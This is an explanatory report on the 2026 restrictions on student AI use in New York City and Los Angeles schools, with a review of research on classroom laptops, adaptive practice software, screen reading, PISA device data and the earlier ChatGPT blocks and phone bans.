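# Parent campaigns and learning research behind the 2026 limits on student AI in New York City and Los Angeles

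## The September 2026 limits and the causes commentators named

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that produces text, images or other content in response to a user's instructions. On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, announced that they were restricting students' use of it for the 2026–27 school year. New York suspended it for children from preschool through eighth grade. Los Angeles blocked it for all students on district-owned devices. Both measures concern student-facing AI, meaning AI that students use themselves. Teachers in both cities may still use AI for their own work.

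In the weeks that followed, commentators attributed the limits mainly to parents' campaigns against classroom technology and to the growing number of studies on how technology affects learning. How well either explanation fits depends partly on the terms of the two measures, which differ more than the headlines suggested.

### New York City

New York's measure is a moratorium that lasts one school year and then comes up for review. It bars schools from using any software with student-facing generative AI from 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. The NYC Mayor's Office, in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), said the moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the system's enrollment. Many products already in classrooms contain such AI. Klein (2026) wrote in the Education Week report *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student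 AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that the district would switch off the AI parts of roughly 38 tools and drop any tool whose AI it could not disconnect. Amira Learning, a widely used reading program, is among the products affected.

High schools get limited use. The city bars companion chatbots, which offer students emotional support, in every grade. All high school students take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and its risks. Beyond that, at most 50,000 of them may join one of five pilots, in no more than five classes per school and under the supervision of a trained teacher. New York City Public Schools, the agency that runs the system, has published the use it expects in each pilot:

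| Pilot | Subject | What students do | Expected use per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quill | English | Read closely and support claims with evidence from the text | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Mathematics | Work through problems with step-by-step coaching and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week, never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Set by the teacher | Practice on texts or videos that the teacher has chosen | 20–40 minutes a week |
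| Playlab | Several | Use applications made for one assignment and check AI output for bias | 45 minutes a week, two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Several | Develop AI solutions to local problems over a semester | One period a week |

The limits include exceptions for students with disabilities, students still learning English, and students in career programs such as computer science. If a disabled student's legal plan includes assistive technology, the law requires the district to supply it regardless of the district's AI policy.

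The city announced limits on screen time together with the moratorium. In these policies, screen time means the minutes a student spends on an individual device during the school day. The only firm limit is a ban on individual screen use through second grade. The district recommends no more than 30 minutes a day for grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes for grades 6 to 8. Tests, remote-learning days, e-books, robotics and coding do not count toward these figures.

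Teachers may use AI to plan lessons and handle operational tasks. They may not use it for grading, for monitoring behavior, or for decisions about a student's placement, promotion or graduation.

The mayor's office promised a review of every technology tool in the schools, covering instructional impact, prior research and safety. The approval process in place at the time of the announcement checked only data privacy and security, according to New York City Public Schools, which says it is committed to building the capacity to judge instructional effectiveness. A new Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, teachers, officials and outside experts is to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027.

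### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles block had probably been in place for some weeks when the public learned of it. Illingworth (2026), in *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI*, dates it to the start of the school year. Officials disclosed it on 2 September at the first meeting of a school board committee on AI, and the board members present had not known about it. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, thought the previous year's rule still applied. According to Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, senior administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's unanimous June vote to limit screen time. That vote had set no limits on AI.

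A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the earlier rule let students aged 13 and over use approved generative AI tools once they had completed digital citizenship lessons and reviewed the district's responsible use policy. This account and Gonez's surprise both count against the claim in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) that Los Angeles had previously issued no specific rules on AI.

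Web-filtering software called Lightspeed stops students' Chromebooks from opening any site or app that it classes as an AI tool. Tablets have a comparable filter. Dale reported for the local broadcaster LAist, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, that the filter also applies on a personal laptop or phone if the student signs in with a district account. Students who do not sign in can use any site or app on their own devices, because the district has no policy yet for devices it does not own. The committee is to send its recommendations to the board by the end of the school year.

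Reports of how many students this affects range from 378,000 to half a million. LAist reported in *LAUSD students head back to school* that the lower figure is projected enrollment for 2026–27, from transitional kindergarten through twelfth grade. The district's own count for the previous year was 392,654, down from 409,108 the year before, according to LAist. The California Department of Education's *Largest & Smallest Public School Districts* lists 497,105 for 2025–26. The state list gives no breakdown, but most of the extra 104,000 or so are probably students at charter schools, which are publicly funded but not run by the district. The 378,000 figure is the better estimate of how many students the block affects.

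The filter left a large gap. Google's search engine puts an AI-generated summary above its results by default, and in September the district could only direct students not to interact with it. Klein (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that students can hardly "unsee" an answer. In mid-November the district narrowed the gap by disabling the summaries on its devices, without an announcement. It called the step temporary, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026). The step may not last in any case, because Google plans to offer schools its search engine only with the AI features included from January 2027, as LA School Report described in *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools*.

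Search is the most visible case. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor whom Klein interviewed, noted that generative AI is now also built into graphics programs, translation apps and software that reads text aloud. Lee guessed that when a district announces a "ban," it mostly means turning off chatbots and the tools that write an essay or solve a math problem for a student. That seems a fair description of Los Angeles. New York's written rule is broader, but its reach in practice will depend on what the district finds in those 38 products.

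### What commentators credited

Most reporters who offered a cause pointed to parents. Klein wrote in Education Week that both policies "grew out of parent concern over ed-tech use in schools". Ed tech here means all the devices and software that schools use for teaching, practice and testing, so Klein was describing unease with classroom computers in general, of which AI was the newest part. Blume, in the Los Angeles Times, likewise placed the Los Angeles block amid rising parent concern about schools' reliance on technology.

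Mills Rodrigo, writing for Tech Policy Press, described a somewhat broader movement, with growing coalitions of parents, teachers and students in both cities. Two of the three campaigners the article quotes by name are New York elementary teachers in the AIM Coalition, the alliance of parent, teacher and advocacy groups that had asked for a two-year moratorium in the city's schools. Anne Lutz Fernandez (2026) gave parents the most credit. *The Backlash Against Too Much Tech in Schools is Good for Democracy* described a grassroots movement, led by parents worried about privacy, safety, mental health and academic success, that was beating back the technology industry. Fernandez supports the movement and holds it up as a model for other protest, so the essay is better evidence of how sympathizers saw the events than of how officials reached their decisions.

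Commentators mentioned research less often, and in looser terms. Dana Goldstein of The New York Times named both a parent-driven movement and research about critical thinking as causes. Sequeira (2026), in *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use*, a report for the news service Stateline, wrote that the bans came as "anxiety over AI's effect on learning intensifies". Such anxiety can come from reading studies or from watching a child do homework. Axios, in *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, called the research mixed. It reported that some studies had found that AI tutors, programs that explain, ask questions and give feedback, can improve learning, while other work had linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. Axios also cited an NPR/Ipsos poll in which 54% of teachers said AI makes critical thinking skills harder to build. The teachers may well be right,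 but the poll did not test students.

*Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*, published on a Stanford University site, discussed both cities' bans alongside a "growing body of evidence" on what happens when students use AI directly, and then discussed a Stanford review of tutoring research. Brookings' *3 reasons why going slow to go fast is the right approach* described the moratoriums as part of a series of state and city limits on phones, screens and AI.

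New York City Public Schools said its approach reflected feedback from families, educators and students, including a public consultation in the spring of 2026. Jennifer Gutiérrez, a member of the city council, called the new guidance "a strong testament to parent and community organizing". Politicians benefit from crediting voters, so remarks like this carry only modest weight. In Los Angeles, the chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, told Dale that AI was an emerging technology and that the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the center of its decision. She mentioned neither parents nor studies. Bridie Lee campaigns with Schools Beyond Screens, a group that Los Angeles parents founded in 2025 to limit classroom technology. She had come to the committee to ask for a moratorium, learned that one already existed, and thanked the staff for "listening to the evidence, the facts".

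### Cause and justification

Commentary on the bans often confuses what caused the decisions with whether the research justifies them. Explaining the cause means finding out who pressed whom, what officials had read, and what else was happening at the time. Whether the research justifies the limits depends on how the software affects children, not on whether parents campaigned. Someone can believe that parents forced the limits through and still think the limits are wise, or think they are foolish. Officials can also act for other reasons without having read the research, however strong it is.

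The two explanations can also be combined, since parents can press a school board by quoting studies to it. If that happened, the limits can't be attributed to the parents or the research alone, and it would be more useful to find out which studies reached officials, who passed them on, and how accurately they were presented.

The parents who spoke in Los Angeles on 2 September cannot have brought about a block that was already in effect, so any influence they had must have come earlier, through the June vote on screen time or private contact with staff. New York had a more permissive draft in March and shelved it after an angry response that spring. Other events may also have contributed. In August Google said it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many students who use Google Classroom, its software for managing coursework, and the Associated Press reported that the bans came a few weeks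 later. New York had a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, and Los Angeles had a new superintendent. These other possible causes don't rule out the parents' influence, but they are a reason to be wary of accounts with a single cause.

Much of the disagreement over whether the limits are justified is about which side must provide evidence. K-12 Dive reported that local advocates argued the technology "has not yet proven to be safe and improve learning". By that standard, a shortage of good studies is a reason to wait. Others would say that a district needs evidence of harm before it takes a tool away, in which case the same shortage counts against the ban. Mamdani's position is closer to that of the advocates, as he said the city would spend the year "studying the impacts of this technology". The city's written announcement does not mention any study of learning.

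### How to read the studies

If researchers surveyed a thousand teenagers and found that those who used chatbots for essays did worse on a test of critical thinking, they would have found a correlation, meaning that the two things vary together. The chatbots may have weakened the students' thinking. But students who already found thinking hard may have turned to chatbots more, or tiredness and overwork may have led students both to use chatbots and to do worse on the test. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as earlier grades. When a news report says AI use is "linked" to some outcome, it is worth checking whether the study showed only a correlation.

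A randomized trial deals with the problem by randomly assigning students, or whole classes or schools, either to use the tool or to go without. With enough participants, the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the tool, within a margin of error. The result still covers only one tool, used in one way for some weeks or months by students of a certain age. It also matters whether students took the final test with the AI or without it, because a student can produce better work with help and learn nothing from it.

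Different studies use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common scale, the effect size:

effect size = (average score with the tool − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students score within one SD of the average.

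If a test has an SD of 100 points, and students with the tool average 520 while students without it average 500, the effect size is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2 SD. On a bell curve, about 58% of the students without the tool score below 520, so an effect of this size moves a student in the middle of that group from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. An effect of −0.2 SD moves the same student down to about the 42nd.

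The gain in percentiles is smaller away from the middle, where students are spread more thinly. A student at the 16th percentile would rise to about the 21st. The calculation also assumes the tool helps everyone equally, which is seldom true. The SD depends on who took the test. Among students of very similar ability, it might be 50 instead of 100, and the same 20 points would equal 0.4 SD. Effect sizes from a selective school and a whole district are therefore not directly comparable.

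The size of a study also matters. With 100 students in each group, an effect size has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 standard deviations either way, so a tool that does nothing could easily produce a result of 0.2. With 1,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.09. Researchers who randomly assign whole classes need even more students, because children who share a teacher tend to get similar results.

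These points affect what New York can learn from its year of study. The moratorium covers every school through eighth grade at once, which leaves no comparison group within the district. High schools apply to join the pilots, and the district decides case by case. Schools that volunteer probably differ from those that do not, at least in their teachers' enthusiasm, so a simple comparison between them would show only a correlation. The district could run a randomized trial if more schools applied than it had places for and it drew lots among them. So far New York City Public Schools has said only that it is developing "a limited evaluation plan".

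## Laptops and tablets in schools, and what studies of them found

American schools began issuing laptops to students about twenty years before ChatGPT appeared, so researchers know far more about classroom computers than about chatbots. Their findings differ, in large part because the studies tested different treatments, such as giving a child a computer, having the child practice fractions on it, or leaving the child free to watch videos on it. Free laptops had no effect on test scores in rural Peru, but math scores in a North Carolina district rose after its schools handed out laptops. A practice program in Delhi produced large gains within months. In international surveys, teenagers who spend the most time on devices at school score lower than moderate users.

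### How the devices spread

In a one-to-one program, the school issues each student a laptop or tablet. Maine started the first statewide program in fall 2002, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How beneficial are 'one-to-one' laptop programs in schools?* Borja reported in *Researchers Weigh Benefits of One Computer Per Lap* (2006) that almost a quarter of US districts and nine states had put millions of dollars into such programs, although the research on achievement was still "largely mixed and preliminary".

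The iPad and the Chromebook, a low-cost laptop that runs Google's software, did not exist at the start of 2010. By 2016 half of American schools had given students their own devices, according to *Logged In, Tuned Out*, an Education Next feature critical of the trend. Districts hoped that devices would raise achievement and help teachers tailor lessons to each child. Some also feared that students without keyboard practice would do badly on state tests, which had recently moved to computers.

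Giving students devices was already becoming more common before the pandemic, which made it nearly universal. In *Technology Support*, a report from the federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), 23% of public school principals said that before the pandemic their school had assigned every student a device to take home, and 45% said so for spring 2020. By September 2021, 96% of public schools told NCES they were giving devices to students who needed them. News reports still quote the 96% figure, including *Techlash grows in education* (Gecker, 2026). It comes from only about 170 schools, NCES labels the data experimental, and it doesn't show how many schools supplied every student. But it is probably right that nearly all schools were providing devices. Education Week (2022) reported 94% a year later, and Scientific American's *Should schools limit kids' screen time?* says 88%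 of public schools now give every child a device.

How much students use the devices is less certain. Education Next reports that students spend an average of 98 minutes a day on screens at school. Modan's *1 in 4 elementary school teachers say students use devices* (September 2026) reports that almost all elementary teachers have students use devices in class, though only a quarter said that students use them for the main lesson. Two-thirds of teachers at all levels would support going back to paper. Some districts have begun to cut back on devices for reasons that have little to do with learning. Gecker reported that Fresno, California, was spending $4 million a year on repairing and replacing laptops and, partly to save money, told its 40,000 elementary students to return the ones they took home.

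### What happened when Peru gave out laptops

In 2005 the MIT Media Lab announced One Laptop per Child, a plan to supply poor countries with cheap, sturdy laptops for children. Peru bought about 902,000, more than any other country. Its government chose by lottery which of several hundred poor rural primary schools would take part, which gave researchers a very large randomized trial.

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) examined 318 schools after 15 months. The program had raised the number of computers per student from 0.12 to 1.18 but had not raised achievement or enrollment.

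Supporters of the program reasonably replied that teachers need more than 15 months to learn how to teach with a new tool, and that some benefits might appear only when the children are older. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024), in *Laptops in the Long-Run*, checked this with a separate set of 531 schools from the same lottery. The government had assigned 296 to the laptop program and 235 to the comparison group. The researchers followed the schools and children through official records until 2019, ten years after the laptops arrived.

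On the national tests that second graders took each year from 2009 to 2016, the two groups of schools scored almost the same. The researchers could rule out, with 95% confidence, an average gain of more than 0.05 SD in mathematics or 0.03 SD in reading. A gain of 0.05 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The final version of the study, *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), reported no significant effect on achievement in secondary school, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on enrolling in university. It did find some evidence that children in the laptop schools were slightly less likely to move up a grade. In the 2024 draft, the difference was about one percentage point.

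The team's 2013 survey of 140 of the schools helps explain the result. The program was supposed to give teachers 40 hours of training, but only about 63% of teachers in the laptop schools said they had received any training with the laptops, compared with 28% in the comparison schools. Teachers in the laptop schools had no better computer skills than other teachers and used computers in class only a little more. The children became much better at operating the laptop, by 0.40 SD, but did no better on tests of reasoning, verbal fluency and coding symbols.

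Two features of the trial make it harder to apply its results to American classrooms. The laptops had no internet access and could not run Windows software, so children could not install video games or open YouTube. Peru therefore tested a computer with some e-books and simple applications, and almost none of the distractions that now worry parents in Los Angeles. The comparison schools also acquired some laptops, reaching 0.4 per student by 2019, which would have slightly reduced any difference between the groups. Even with these limits, the trial does not support the hope that children learn more simply because they have a computer.

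### One-to-one programs in richer countries

Zheng and colleagues published a meta-analysis of school laptop programs in 2016, pooling the results of earlier studies to estimate an average effect. They reviewed 96 studies from 2001 to 2015 and judged only 10 rigorous enough to use in estimating the effect on achievement, as they explained in The Christian Science Monitor. Most of the others were small case studies in one or a few schools. Across the 10, students with laptops did better in English, writing, mathematics and science, according to Education Week (2016), while the effect on reading was not statistically significant. Zheng called the gains "small but noteworthy". They were noticeably smaller than those from individual tutoring or smaller classes.

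Ten studies are not much evidence, and most of the schools in them were studied before Chromebooks existed. Districts that bought laptops early were probably also more enthusiastic than average and had teachers with a plan for using them, which would make the results better than a typical district could expect.

Mooresville, North Carolina, looks like such a case. The district launched its laptop program in 2009, and researchers compared its results from 2005 to 2013 with those of neighboring districts that had no program. According to Genota's (2018) summary in *Research Report*, mathematics scores rose, reading results were mixed, and students spent no more time on homework but did more of it on a computer. The mathematics gain was modest at first but reached 0.15 to 0.17 SD after four to five years, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. The slow rise fits the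 idea that teachers need time. However, Mooresville was not randomly assigned to receive laptops, so the effects of anything else that changed there but not in neighboring districts would be attributed to the laptops.

European studies covering more schools have found smaller effects. *Teaching technology and test scores* (2023) compared changes in sixth-grade scores at Swedish primary schools that had just started one-to-one programs with changes at schools that had not yet started them, which cancels out lasting differences between schools. On average, it found no important effect in language or mathematics, though children of highly educated parents improved slightly in Swedish and English. In Norway, an evaluation of tablets in primary schools, which included 15,708 pupils in total, found limited effects on national test results, some positive and some negative.

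Taken together, these studies found that the average effect of a one-to-one program is between zero and a small gain. They don't support the claim that laptops transform learning. They also don't show the broad damage some critics of classroom technology describe, but most of the data come from before the pandemic, when students spent less of the day on their devices.

### Practice software that adapts to the student

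The best results in this field come from programs that set exercises, check the answers and use them to choose the next question. Mindspark, an Indian program, is the standard example. It tests what a student can already do and starts there, even if that is several grades below the official syllabus. This matters in India, where teachers usually follow the textbook for the student's grade and many students have fallen years behind it.

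Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian recruited 619 students, mainly of middle-school age, from government schools in Delhi for *Disrupting Education?* (2019). A lottery gave about half of them free places at after-school Mindspark centers. The centers opened six days a week, and students spent half of each 90-minute session on the Mindspark software and half in a small group with a teaching assistant. After four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi than the losers. The mathematics gain, which is very large by the standards of education research, would take a student from the 50th percentile to the 64th.

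It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the software, because the lottery winners also received several extra hours of instruction a week, part of it from a person. Cueto and colleagues list the Mindspark trial among 13 studies of learning platforms that had more positive results than laptop handouts, and note that this was especially true where the program ran after school and added teaching time. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a Cato Institute research brief based on the same study, makes the point more strongly, saying that researchers know much less about how to use technology in an ordinary lesson so that students learn more. An American school that uses a practice program during the school day is usually replacing some other teaching with it.

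J-PAL, a research network based at MIT that runs randomized trials of social programs, has supported reviews of this literature. The fullest, *Upgrading Education with Technology* (Escueta, Nickow and colleagues, 2020), concentrates on wealthy countries. It found that access to a computer alone does little to improve schoolchildren's grades and test scores. About two-thirds of the educational software trials it counted showed significant gains, most often in mathematics. Mathematics suits such programs because a computer can mark an answer at once and the skills build on one another in a fairly fixed order.

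Developers and enthusiastic researchers ran many of these trials on products they had chosen, in schools that had agreed to use them properly. The tools in an average classroom are less carefully selected. Education Next counts 48 different digital tools a year for the average student, and its review of the few rigorous American studies since the pandemic found that any gains were mostly tied to specific programs, such as a mathematics practice tool that helped third graders. Rebecca Silverman, an education researcher at Stanford, told Scientific American that the challenge for educators is "figuring out what is helpful" and dropping the rest. Few districts have the staff to do that for dozens of products, and New York's approval process had checked only privacy and security.

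### Reading on paper and on screen

Much screen time in school is plain reading, without adaptive software. *Don't throw away your printed books* (Delgado, Vargas and colleagues, 2018) pooled 54 studies, with about 171,000 participants, that compared how well people understood similar texts on paper and on screen. People understood more on paper, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The advantage was clearer when readers had a time limit and when the text was informational, as most school reading is. The researchers found no clear difference for stories alone.

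The gap widened over the period the studies covered, 2000 to 2017, even as children grew up with screens. A common explanation is that people get used to skimming on phones and websites, then skim everything else they read on a screen. The meta-analysis could not test that directly.

*A Comparison of Children's Reading on Paper and Screen* (Furenes, Kucirkova and Bus, 2021) pooled 39 studies with 1,812 participants aged one to eight. Children understood less on a screen than on paper when the digital book was just a copy of the printed one. They understood more on a screen when the digital version had additions that supported the story, such as animation of the events in the text. A built-in dictionary helped with vocabulary but either had no effect on comprehension or harmed it.

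These are experiments, so the differences are probably real. Researchers still argue over how much they matter, as Chalkbeat's *A viral case against screens in schools is winning converts* (2026) noted. The experiments typically test how well students understand one passage minutes after reading it. They don't show whether a child who reads mostly on a Chromebook for five years becomes a weaker reader, which is much harder to study. But for a school choosing between a printed textbook and a PDF of it, the evidence favors the printed one.

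### Distraction and the open internet

Teachers complain mainly that students use school devices for things other than schoolwork. Education Next cites a New York Times survey in which 70% of teachers said school-issued devices distract from schoolwork, and an Education Week survey in which 56% of educators called off-task behavior on laptops, tablets or desktops a major source of distraction. Anna Soffer, who teaches sixth grade in Los Angeles, told Gecker that she competes daily with the video game Minecraft for her students' attention. Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Virginia, told Chalkbeat that if children can find something more fun to do on a Chromebook, "they will".

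Two large American studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest how an open internet connection at home may affect test scores. In 2020 Chicago offered free broadband to low-income families for up to four years. Its schools had already made sure that every student had a device, so the program added only the connection. Schachner, Marwell and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Closing the Digital Divide During COVID-19*, analyzed records for 77,056 students in grades 5 to 8. When families joined the program, engagement and achievement rose among students who had been doing well before the pandemic and fell among those who had been doing badly. The pattern was similar after students returned to classrooms.

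Families chose whether to sign up. The researchers based their estimates on 24,854 moderately disadvantaged students, fewer than a quarter of whom belonged to families that signed up. They adjusted for earlier grades, attendance and family circumstances, which removes many of the obvious differences between those who joined and those who did not. But they could not tell why a family had joined or what else was happening at home in 2020.

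*Expanded High-Speed Broadband Internet Access at Home and Student Achievement* (Pardo, Schachner and colleagues, 2026) studied a federal subsidy that helped 23 million low-income households pay for internet service. Across 7,825 districts from 2021–22 to 2023–24, a doubling of the number of households using the subsidy was associated with a fall in disadvantaged students' achievement of 0.02 SD in mathematics and 0.05 SD in reading. These effects are small, about 3% and 8% of the gap between disadvantaged students and the rest. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on students from better-off families, whom the subsidy should not have affected, and the results supported their conclusion.

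More access may therefore have done some harm, and in Chicago the harm fell on students who were already struggling. The Swedish result is similar, since only children of highly educated parents gained. One interpretation is that students who can already work alone use the access to study, and others use it to play games. None of these studies recorded what students did online, but this interpretation fits teachers' reports and would also explain why averages for whole districts are near zero.

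### What PISA can and cannot show

People arguing about school screens most often cite figures from the Programme for International Student Assessment, or PISA. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses it to test 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science and to survey them about their habits.

In the 2022 round of PISA, students who spent no time on devices for learning at school averaged 456 points in mathematics. Those who spent up to an hour a day scored 25 points higher, or about a quarter of a standard deviation on PISA's original scale, where 100 points equaled one standard deviation. According to the OECD's summary, students who spent up to five hours a day still scored higher than those who spent none. Students who spent five to seven hours a day scored 12 points lower than those who spent three to five hours, and students who spent more than seven hours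 scored lower still.

The 25-point advantage associated with an hour on a device shrank to 14 points when the OECD compared students and schools with similar social and economic backgrounds. Nearly half of the advantage therefore reflected differences between richer and poorer students. The remaining 14 points may partly reflect other differences between students that the OECD did not measure, so the result does not establish an hour as a recommended amount of device time.

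Students who spent up to an hour a day on devices for fun at school also scored higher in mathematics than those who spent none, by 20 points before adjustment and 10 after. This is probably because 15-year-olds who never use a device at school differ from the rest in ways the survey misses, rather than because games and videos raise scores. Non-users may attend schools that are short of equipment or badly organized. The OECD suggests a similar explanation for students who never use devices to learn.

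The correlation can also make heavy use look harmful when it helps. Suppose a school gives its weakest students 90 minutes a week on a practice program and everyone else 20. The weakest students start the year at 440 points, and the program lifts them to 450. The others start at 500 and reach 502. A survey at the end of the year would find heavy users scoring 52 points below light users, even though the program helped both groups and helped the heavy users most. The OECD gives the same warning about lessons and homework, where very long hours also go with lower mathematics scores. The extra time may be remedial, so the correlation doesn't show that more study harms learning. Education Next cites studies in which American fourth and eighth graders who used devices more read worse, and these have the same weakness.

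The newest round, PISA 2025, tested mainly science and came out in September 2026. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that students in its member countries spend an average of 1.7 hours a day on devices for learning at school, down from 2.0 hours in 2022, and another 1.1 hours on leisure. As in earlier rounds, students who use devices for learning for up to five hours a day score higher in science than those who don't use them at all and those who use them for longer. With leisure use, scores still decline after the first hour.

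In the 2025 PISA survey, 28% of students said that devices distract their classmates in most or all science lessons. Fewer than 10% said so in Japan, Korea and the participating parts of China, so having devices in class does not inevitably cause this much distraction. In more than two-thirds of the countries with data, students who reported such distraction had lower science scores. The OECD estimated the gap in mathematics in 2022 at three-quarters of a year of schooling, but that figure also counted distraction in only some lessons. The question covers phones as well as school laptops, and noisy or badly run classes probably have both more distraction and lower scores. In three countries, students who reported distraction had higher scores. Still, the distraction findings agree with other evidence better than the rest of the PISA data does, since teachers, the broadband studies and common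 experience all suggest the same thing.

Australia's education minister, Jason Clare, was less careful when the 2025 PISA results came out, saying they showed that "the more kids are online, the more their results decline". The news site EducationHQ reported his claim alongside the view of a researcher who had pointed out that PISA cannot establish cause and effect. The data don't even show a steady decline in results as students spend more time on devices for learning at school.

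### What the research supports about minutes

The new policies mostly limit total time. New York recommends a limit of 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 in grades 6 to 8. Carrillo reported in *Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits* (2026) that the first version of a Missouri bill set a limit of 45 minutes a day. Education Next gives a figure of 98 minutes for the average American student, more than twice New York's higher limit.

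No trial described here assigned students to different amounts of total screen time, so no trial supports 30 minutes over 60, or 45 over 90. PISA is the only source that measures time directly, but it is a poor guide to these limits because it covers 15-year-olds, who are older than the children New York's figures apply to. Its lowest category of use also runs from just above zero to one hour, which includes both of New York's figures. If anything, PISA's correlations are weak evidence against the idea that an hour a day is harmful.

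Several researchers object to counting minutes. Elizabeth Keren-Kolb, an education researcher at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that most studies linking heavy screen use to harm looked at five or six hours of passive entertainment, which she considers very different from writing a paper or doing research in class. She said that studies linking digital media to lower achievement found the connection with television and video games, not with total screen time. Silverman called Los Angeles's limit "a blunt way to address a problem". Tracy Weeks of Instructure, the company that makes the classroom software Canvas, told Carrillo that "not all minutes are equal". Instructure has an obvious interest in the question, but the research on practice software and on distraction supports the remark.

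The case for a cap is stronger than these objections suggest. If giving students laptops adds almost nothing to their scores on average, taking away most of the laptop time should lower their average scores very little, and the time can go to something else. A limit is also easy for teachers to apply and parents to understand, whereas a rule that allows only effective uses would require someone to know which uses are effective. In PISA 2025, students whose science classes used devices in every or nearly every lesson were the most likely to report distraction. Less device time would probably reduce distraction, though blocking games and video sites would address it more directly.

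Schools have changed since most of the studies were done, which weakens this argument. In a New York Times survey cited by Education Next, half of teachers said their core curriculum required students to work online. Studies of handing out laptops in 2009 therefore don't show what happens when schools remove them from classes built around them, and nobody has yet measured the effect on scores. Elizabeth Tipton, a Northwestern University statistician who calls herself an ed-tech skeptic, told Chalkbeat that she knows of no high-quality summary of the research on educational technology as a whole. She said the uses are too varied and the products change so fast that studies soon go out of date.

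A cap also limits good and bad uses alike unless schools decide which to keep. Los Angeles has recommended that students spend about 90 minutes a week on i-Ready, a program that sets personalized lessons in mathematics and language arts. Over five days, that is 18 minutes a day, out of the 30 that New York recommends for grades 3 to 5. The software half of a Mindspark session took 45 minutes, which is all the daily time New York recommends for middle-school students.

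## Phone bans and the first ChatGPT blocks, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks the New York City and Los Angeles school districts had blocked it on their networks. They eased the blocks in 2023, the year Florida became the first state to ban phones in class. The phone bans lasted and spread, and campaigners in New York later cited them as a reason to act early on AI.

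### The first ChatGPT blocks

Los Angeles was first to block ChatGPT, in December 2022. It blocked the site on all its networks and devices to "protect academic honesty, while a risk/benefit assessment is conducted", according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. New York's block became public in the first week of January 2023. Jenna Lyle, a district spokeswoman, told Government Technology that the department had imposed it in December because schools asked for it. Mills Rodrigo wrote that Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed. Chicago left the site open and kept it under review.

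Los Angeles was mainly worried about cheating. New York gave broader reasons, which resemble the arguments of 2026. Lyle said ChatGPT might harm learning, raised concerns about its safety and accuracy, and argued that quick answers do not build critical thinking. ChatGPT was only weeks old, so nobody had measured any of this. Schools could still request access to teach about AI, according to *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2023). Most of the people Klein interviewed thought the block was a mistake. Joseph South of the International Society for Technology in Education pointed out that a student could use ChatGPT at home and paste the result into an assignment. Mary Beth Hertz, a Philadelphia teacher, said the block would effectively shut out only students without a computer or internet connection at home.

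By February the New York chancellor, David Banks, was looking for "guardrails" that would let schools use the tool, City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023) reported. In May he announced the reversal in an essay, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. Banks argued that fear had led the district to overlook what AI could do for students and teachers, and that students would go on to work in a world where they needed to understand it, according to Klein's *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (2023). As evidence, he cited a Queens middle school where teachers had used ChatGPT to debate the ethics of AI and check its accuracy. Banks also mentioned that his staff had begun talks with technology industry leaders, which Fox News noted as another influence. That October the district announced an AI Policy Lab, which Klein covered in *180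 Degree Turn* (2023). In September 2024 Banks told administrators that AI could "revolutionize how we function as a school system", according to Chalkbeat's *AI's new role in NYC schools?* (2024).

Los Angeles had described its block as provisional from the start. In August 2023 its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said the district was considering a more permissive policy, and by March 2024 it was launching its own AI chatbot. PACE, a California education-policy research center, called the early blocks well-meaning but outdated.

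Neither the blocks nor their removal was based on research about learning. One school's experience and a forecast about jobs were weak grounds for allowing chatbots in New York, the country's largest district, though the case for blocking them had been no stronger. Educators had asked for the block, and there seems to have been little organized resistance when officials lifted it. Mills Rodrigo expects the 2026 limits would be much harder to lift, because the parents and teachers who wanted them are now organized.

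### How phone bans spread

Florida's 2023 law barred students from using phones during lessons and let districts go further. By September 2025, 30 states had banned or restricted phones or recommended that districts do so (Figlio and Özek, 2025, *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*). By November 2026, at least 40 states and the District of Columbia had bans or restrictions (Barshay, 2026, *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*).

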